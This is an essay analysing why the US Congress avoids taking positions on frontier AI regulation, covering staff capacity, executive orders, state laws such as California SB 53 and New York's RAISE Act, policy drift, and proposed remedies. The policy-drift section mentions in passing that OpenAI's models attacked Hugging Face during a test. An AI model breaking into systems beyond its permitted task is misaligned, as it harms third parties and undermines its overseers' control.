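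Few members of Congress have expertise in AI. Ted Lieu wrote in 2023 that he was one of three members with a degree in computer science. Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's course in machine learning. This shortage matters less than it seems to, since few of the members who write health law are doctors, and members rely on their staff for technical knowledge. On frontier AI, much of the work has fallen to a few offices.

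### How avoidance could weaken capacity

Silence could make it harder for legislators to form a coalition. A sponsor needs to know which colleagues would accept a weaker clause on state laws in return for a stronger audit, and cannot learn this from members who say only that AI needs guardrails. However, coalitions can also fail because members know one another's positions too well. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes how a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft in June, and the party split between those who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules.

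The effect on hiring is more plausible. A House member may employ only 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject from farm policy to foreign wars. They also answer the mail. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* cites estimates that the House receives about 30 million messages a year, or roughly 190 a day for each member. A member who does not intend to work on frontier AI has little reason to use one of 18 places on someone who understands it. If voters or an emergency later force the member to decide, the office will have to depend on party leaders, lobbyists or a few colleagues. I know of no survey of how many offices have made this choice.

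There is little evidence that avoidance keeps bills from being written. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) forecasts many more. A few members can draft a great deal, as Obernolte and Trahan did, but on their own they cannot find the faults in one another's drafts. That is normally the work of a committee whose members have studied the subject.

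Avoidance harms agencies most directly, because an agency can only use powers that Congress has given it. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide what a law means, though Congress can still grant an agency discretion in the law's text. An agency that wanted to require approval for frontier models would have to find that power in a law written for something else, then persuade a court that the law grants it.

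President Biden tried a route like this in 2023, when he used a 1950 law on defence production to require frontier developers to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on whether the law allowed it. The government's main office for testing frontier models also began without its own law. Senators John Hickenlooper, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill to authorise it in April 2024 and had to reintroduce the bill in early 2026. The Trump administration had renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but the February 2026 announcement from Hickenlooper's office still quoted him calling it the "U.S. AI Safety Institute". The four senators have taken a public position, but without a vote on their bill, a president could still close or redirect the office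 almost at will.

### Whether weak capacity causes the silence

Silence on AI probably did not cause Congress's general weakness, because Congress cut its staff and closed its technology office three decades before the AI super PACs appeared. At most, silence has slowed the growth of expertise on AI, and the causation may run mainly the other way, with members keeping quiet because they lack the help they would need to form a view.

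Legislators have often said they know little about AI. In 2023 Senator Michael Bennet proposed a task force on AI because the issues were "not well understood", according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrat proposes bill for task force to investigate artificial intelligence*. That June, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, admitted that in many ways Congress was "starting from scratch", according to Jalonick (2023) in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*. Both men wanted Congress to act, so their remarks are more believable than the same words from a politician trying to avoid the subject. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, in which better-staffed state legislators were more willing to learn about AI, is consistent with their accounts.

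But Congress did try to learn about AI. Schumer held nine forums for senators in the autumn of 2023, and he and three colleagues published a plan the following May. In December 2024 a House task force of 24 members, half from each party, issued a report with 89 recommendations. By the time Leading the Future started, members could get a serious introduction to AI policy in an afternoon, yet Congress passed no law on frontier models. Legislators can decide whether the largest developers should face an audit without knowing how to train a model, so limited capacity better explains why they are vague about particulars, such as what an auditor should test, than why they won't say whether there should be audits at all.

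The two causes could also reinforce each other, because members who are unsure keep quiet and then don't hire the people who could resolve their uncertainty. But if this cycle were very strong, the warnings of September 2026 would not have drawn so many members into the debate within days.

### Who acts while Congress waits

When Congress does not decide, presidents and states often do. After Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened those states' access to some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but it can make the law expensive to defend, and states considering new laws have to take that cost into account.

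The order doesn't prove that Congress had become too weak to restrain the president, because Trump's party controlled both chambers. In Bolton and Thrower's post-war data, presidents issue more orders when their party controls Congress, even a strong one, because a friendly Congress gives them more freedom. The next two years will be a better test. If Congress has enough capacity on AI, Trump should issue fewer orders about it once Democrats control both chambers. If he issues more, Congress will resemble the pre-war Congress on AI, however strong it is on other subjects.

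Thin majorities may also have helped the president act alone. In *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) found that governors acted alone more freely where polarisation was high and majorities were small, because the legislature could not easily retaliate. They studied more than 24,000 orders (Vanderbilt University, 2019). Republicans passed the 2025 tax bill by one vote in each chamber, so a Republican Congress could hardly have gathered the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

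Policy that the executive makes alone can also be hard to see. In August 2026 the White House gave a handful of companies the outline of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but did not publish the details. According to LaCasse, more than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the document. In late September Trump announced that leading technology firms had agreed to police themselves. Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the head of a White House task force on superintelligence, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Both senators had positions on AI, but they were asking the executive for a comprehensive approach that the Senate had not produced.

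States went further than the White House, and did it by passing laws.

| State law | Signed | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | The largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| California SB 813 | 2026 | A state agency designates independent organisations to assess frontier models |
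| California AB 1405 | 2026 | AI auditors have to join a state register |

These laws are evidence that legislators can take positions despite rich opponents, but the strength of that evidence depends on when each law passed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before the super PAC Leading the Future started, so only Governor Hochul had to decide on it under that threat. California passed SB 53 a few weeks after both Leading the Future and Meta had announced their super PACs, when nobody knew how they would behave. The two 2026 laws are the strongest evidence, because California's legislators passed them after watching the industry's campaign against Alex Bores.

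Other factors also made it easier for California legislators to take positions on AI. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, and many of those seats are safe. OpenAI said in September that it supported state laws that would strengthen the wider system for AI safety. California's legislature also ranks first in Squire's index of legislative professionalism, and New York's ranks near the top. The states that wrote the leading frontier AI laws had an unusual amount of staff and time, which fits the view that capacity lets legislators take positions. But both are also large Democratic states, and two states are too few to separate the explanations.

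### Policy drift

When legislators do nothing, a policy's effects can still change because the world around it changes. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this policy drift. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has reduced its value by about a third without any member of Congress voting for a cut. Drift suits legislators who want to avoid blame, since voters can't connect the result to anyone's action.

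AI causes policy drift much faster than inflation does. The main federal law against hacking dates from 1986 and punishes people who intentionally break into computers. To bring charges under it after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, a prosecutor would have had to find a person who intended the break-in, and there may not have been one. The law became less useful without anyone weakening it, because software began doing things that Congress had assumed only people would do.

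In 2023, Schumer planned to say in a speech that "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new," according to 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space*. Passing a law quickly, the usual response to this concern, would not keep the law from becoming outdated. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third as much computing each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the FRONTIER Act's definition would no longer cover it. A new law would need a way to update its thresholds, and Congress would need staff who noticed when those thresholds were out of date.

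### What can be said for silence

Some of this delay may have been wise. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but can't foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology has become hard to change. A legislator who accepts that early harms are hard to foresee has a good reason to wait. The European Union's AI Act supports waiting, because the European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. But the Act can also support the case against waiting. The negotiators could add the rules within about a year because they already had a draft, a timetable and officials who knew the subject.

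Silence can also leave room for bargaining. Senators who have publicly promised never to accept federal preemption will struggle to agree to it in exchange for mandatory audits. The political scientists Binder and Lee have argued that privacy helps legislators reach agreements because they can explore a concession without immediately having to defend it in public. By contrast, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call Schumer's decision to hold so much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023 a consequential mistake.

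Both arguments could be right about different stages of legislation. Secrecy is useful once legislators have a text to negotiate over, and the 2023 forums took place before the Senate had one. The forums taught senators something, but the public could not learn which senators had doubts or what the companies had told them. Because secrecy is useful for bargaining, the bargaining defence applies only to members who negotiate in private while staying quiet in public.

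The case for letting states experiment is stronger. California and New York are trying different rules on the largest developers, and a federal law overriding the states in 2025 would have stopped both. But Congress protected these experiments by taking a position, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the override. Its later silence left them exposed to the December order. Congress can also learn from the experiments only if its staff read the incident reports, compare the audits and work out which rule did more good, and avoiding the issue discourages members from hiring those staff.

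### Remedies

Senators have proposed a select committee on AI. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported one call in September. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, a release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, describes another, for a committee with leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. After the election, the idea became an issue in the contest between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. In a letter to both men on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee that would complement the existing ones.

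Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and more active oversight by existing committees, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs. The dispute is partly about territory, because AI falls under nearly every committee and a new one would take attention from the rest. In the House, where Lieu and Bill Foster were leading a similar effort, LaCasse reported that the plan might struggle to win over Democrats whose committees already oversee AI. One count cited by Giella had 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three opposed to Schumer but backing no one else, and about 31 unclear or undecided, which means more than half of the new majority was avoiding a position on who should lead it.

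A select committee would directly address the problem of hiring and learning. Its members would have a reason to study AI, extra staff, and colleagues to bargain with. It would do less about fear, because most select committees can investigate and recommend but can't send a bill to the floor. The House committee on competition with China, created in 2023, works this way. Members could use a committee like that to put off a hard question. The House gave more power to a select committee in 2002, when nine members combined the recommendations of a dozen committees into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. The committee's deadline, and any guarantee of a vote, will help show whether the Senate wants a decision on AI.

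New subpoena power will help Democrats once they take control on 3 January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations they say they will pursue. An investigation can uncover facts that a company would not volunteer, and it commits members to very little, so cautious members may prefer it to legislation.

Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so members could revive it just by funding it. The office would help members who are quiet because they are unsure, and would make uncertainty a less convincing excuse for the others, though it would not make any member more willing to take a political risk. It would cost little but probably be slow, since the old office often took a year or more to produce a major report.

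When members feared blame for closing military bases after the Cold War, Congress set up an independent commission to draw up a list, which the president had to accept or reject as a whole. The list then took effect unless both chambers voted to stop it within 45 days. Members could vote to save a base in their district, knowing it would close anyway. A panel of experts could update the thresholds for frontier models in the same way, so the law would be less likely to become outdated. But the commission worked because most members already agreed that some bases had to close. Members don't agree on whether a federal AI law should override state laws, and Congress would have to pass a law to create the panel. Voters would also find it harder to hold members responsible for the result.

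Better disclosure of outside spending would only partly address donors' threats. The DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors, fell short in the Senate in 2022 on a 49–49 vote. It could reveal who funds nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action. Voters who learn that an AI super PAC paid for an advertisement say they would hold that against the candidate it helps. But Leading the Future's biggest donors are already public, and that did not stop the attack on Bores. Disclosure would also miss threats that work before a group spends any money.
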